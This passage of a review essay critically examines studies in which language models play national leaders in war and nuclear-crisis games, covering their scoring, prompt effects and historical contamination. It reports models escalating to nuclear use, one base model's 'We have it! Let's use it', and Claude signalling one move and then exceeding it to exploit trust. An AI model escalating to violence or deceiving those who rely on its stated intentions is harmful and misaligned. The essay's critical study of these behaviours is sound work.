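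The agents responded more to the history they were given than to the balance of power. Tripling France's forces and cutting Germany's to a third changed little, but the two countries stopped fighting each other once the researchers deleted their old disputes from the profiles. Theories that explain war by the relative strength of states predict the opposite. Agents declared war in the first round when the general instructions encouraged aggression, and kept the peace for all ten rounds when the instructions urged caution. The frequency of war in such a game therefore partly reflects how the researchers worded it.

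### Crises between invented countries

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, invented eight countries named after colors, with aims loosely based on those of real states. They ran 150 simulations, ten for each combination of five models and three opening situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack). In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that these actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

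Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. When the simulation began calmly, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Most of the rises across models and situations weren't statistically significant, but no model's score fell significantly in any situation. Every model built up its armed forces. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in 0.1 to 0.2 percent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used them.

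The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear, and it once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." A model picking at random would choose each of the 27 actions about 4 percent of the time, so some of the nuclear actions may come from a poor grasp of the task rather than aggression. GPT-4 also began as a base model trained on a great deal of human writing, but it launched no nuclear attacks, which suggests that what developers do after that first stage can matter a great deal.

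In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) replaced the game with a single question, which makes it easier to see what changes the answer. He told GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power with a plan for war, gave it seven facts about the likely consequences, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion. Each fact had two versions, such as high or low odds of victory, so five scenarios produced 5 × 2⁷ = 640 prompts, and he ran each one 100 times.

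The average answer was 35, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. Strong public support at home raised the answer by 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by 23. The four negative consequences together lowered it by only 29 points. Of these, international condemnation lowered it the most (9 points) and civilian deaths in the invaded country the least (6 points).

Chupilkin then gave four more models one scenario, which closely resembles Russia's position before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The paper calls the results "remarkably consistent", but they seem to vary more than that suggests. Even with the same text, the average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Better odds of victory made Sonnet less willing to invade. A closing window of opportunity, which Goldstein would expect to encourage a preventive war, raised Sonnet's score by 19 points but barely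 changed GPT-4o-mini's.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In the most widely reported experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a number, up to 1,000, for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

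The paper reports a figure of 95 percent for two different results. In 95 percent of the games, or 20 out of 21, both sides at least signaled that they might use nuclear weapons. In 95 percent, at least one side crossed what Payne calls the tactical threshold. News reports said that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The university's announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the first result in its headline and quotes Payne on the second.

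A model crossed the tactical threshold if its action was numbered 450 or higher. The lowest of these actions is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, but actions 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. Random accidents in the game could also push a model across the threshold. The 95 percent of games counted as crossing it may therefore include some in which no model deliberately used a nuclear weapon.

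| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signaled possible nuclear use | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached 450 or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14%, both by accident |
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 1–3 | 0–4 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 3–5 | 6–2 |

These percentages count each side of each game separately. By that count, 32 of the 42 sides crossed the tactical threshold, or 76 percent. Counting single decisions gives a far lower figure. A critique of the study, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model chose an action at or above the threshold more than 11 percent of the time. The low figure and the high one are compatible, because an average game included about 31 decisions. If 9 percent of decisions crossed the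 threshold, independently of one another, the chance of at least one crossing in a game would be

$$1 - 0.91^{31} \approx 0.95$$

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most between games with a deadline and games without one. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in one of six chances without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting its game against itself as two chances. If deadlines made no difference and the cases were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000. When it was behind on the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

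Japan's leaders reasoned in much the same way in 1941. But the deadline may not be the whole explanation, because most of the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, and Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

### What the game rewarded

In *Do AIs Use Nukes 95% of the Time?*, the historian Campo objects that the scenarios pushed the models toward nuclear weapons. One scenario included the words "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", and another included a warning that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Campo argues that no government faced anything so extreme in the Cold War, and that in 1962 several senior American politicians urged Kennedy to attack Cuba over much less.

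Campo's objection is a good reason not to conclude that the models are more aggressive than humans, since Payne had no human players respond to the same texts. Payne does cite an earlier comparison in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The objection explains less about the nine games without a deadline, in which the loser stood to lose allies or status but did not face annihilation. By Payne's figures, eight of those games also crossed the threshold.

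The scoring may be a bigger problem. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. No game could end in a negotiated settlement. Short of full nuclear war by both sides, the fighting destroyed forces but did not reduce what the winner could gain. In Fearon's model, a deal is possible because both sides can save what a war would destroy, and Payne's game left them little to save. Payne finds it puzzling and somewhat alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, but this is less puzzling given that a concession lost ground and gained nothing in return. Payne's results are therefore consistent with bargaining theory.

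Accidents in the games could only escalate the conflict. Once a model had gone as far as nuclear signaling, each of its actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into one that was up to three steps more extreme. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* emphasizes that they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. Payne reports all this but also writes that GPT "proved willing" to reach the highest level, even though it got there only by accident.

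Only the side that had an accident knew it was one. No model ever told its opponent, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so, and models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. Human governments have the same problem when they hold information that a rival can't check.

### Players that have read the history

None of these results is an independent check on history, because the models learned from text that includes many accounts of past wars and scholars' theories about them. If the usual account of 1914 is mistaken, a model trained on it will probably repeat the mistake, so agreement between the model and the account adds little support to either.

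Hua and colleagues tried to hide the history from their models by replacing the real names. Britain became Country B, Germany became Country G, and Alsace-Lorraine became "two iron mines". To test whether this worked, they also ran the 1914 scenario with the real names and told the agents to reproduce what had happened.

| | Alliances, disguised | Alliances, real names | Wars, disguised | Wars, real names |
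|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 97% | 55% | 14% |
| Claude 2 | 61% | 97% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 97% | 8% | 13% |

In the games with real names, all three models reproduced the same alliances almost perfectly by the second round. They scored badly on wars because they declared nearly every war of 1914 to 1918 at once. The disguised games varied much more between models and between runs, and included treaties that never existed. Hua and colleagues conclude that the models in the disguised games were reasoning rather than remembering.

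That goes too far, because the comparison changed the instructions as well as the names. It shows that the models could repeat the history of 1914 when asked, but a model might also recognize 1914 and draw on it more loosely without being asked. The disguise was also thin, since the United States kept its name and Country B was still a constitutional monarchy with a colonial empire and the world's strongest navy.

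In a second test, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of a false history in which Austria-Hungary never declared war and the First World War never happened. They then ran the game seven more times, and it still ended in a general war. This is some evidence that the model wasn't following the story of 1914, but GPT-3.5 had started wars almost at random before the extra training, so it had hardly been following that story anyway. GPT-4 would have been a better subject because it came much closer to history. The false examples also used countries' real names, while the game apparently still disguised them, so the model may not have connected the two.

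Payne defends the later study against a similar charge, that a setting so close to the Cold War cued the models' behavior. The three models played both sides and were given the same texts, yet they behaved differently from one another. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without a nuclear strike, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. These differences show that the setting alone didn't determine the outcome, and they count against theories that predict a state's conduct from its situation alone. The models' reasoning may still have depended on what they had read, since two people can draw different lessons from the same books.

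Payne adds that models copying the Cold War would have managed their crises carefully, because no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But models learn from everything written about war, including wars that never happened. Payne mentions the Cold War strategists who regarded tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and Campo describes American war games of the 1980s in which NATO might use one to stop a Soviet breakthrough. Rivera and colleagues suspect, though they haven't tested it, that scholars of international relations create a related bias by writing more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down.

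Sometimes the models' reasoning came directly from their instructions. In every game about a shift in power, models talked of seizing their chance, which Payne counts as support for theories about rising and declining powers. But in one of those games, Claude was repeating its instructions when it noted that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

History could also be more relevant because models learn from human writing. If artificial agents learn from books how states behave and then act the same way, their conduct would resemble the historical record. But books would give them a distorted picture, because wars and crises fill far more pages than the disputes that governments settled quietly.

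### From a game to real stakes

A model in one of these games has nothing of its own at stake and plays a leader whom someone else has described, so its behavior may only show that it plays the part well. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it wrote about using its unpredictability as a tool. It made some of those remarks while playing a premier whose profile described him as unpredictable and dramatic. But Payne reports that Gemini was also erratic when it played the other side, so the role can't fully explain its behavior.

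Suppose a model that would use force in reality escalates in 95 percent of such games, and a model that never would still escalates in 80 percent, because the story and the rules favor escalation. Seeing a model escalate then multiplies the odds that it would use force in reality by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2, which raises an initial estimate of 50 percent to about 54 percent. Seeing a model refuse to escalate would be more informative, because it would multiply the odds by 0.05/0.2, or one quarter, and lower the estimate from 50 to 20 percent. GPT-5.2 appeared to be a model that refuses to escalate until it had a deadline, which is a reason to test a model under several kinds of pressure before trusting its restraint.

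Games are better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it outside a game. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle range of the conflict, 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adjust. A few games are enough to show that a model can build trust and then exploit it, just as a few conquests are enough to show that small forces can win. Nobody has watched a model make a state's decisions for real. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), though models already advise human strategists.
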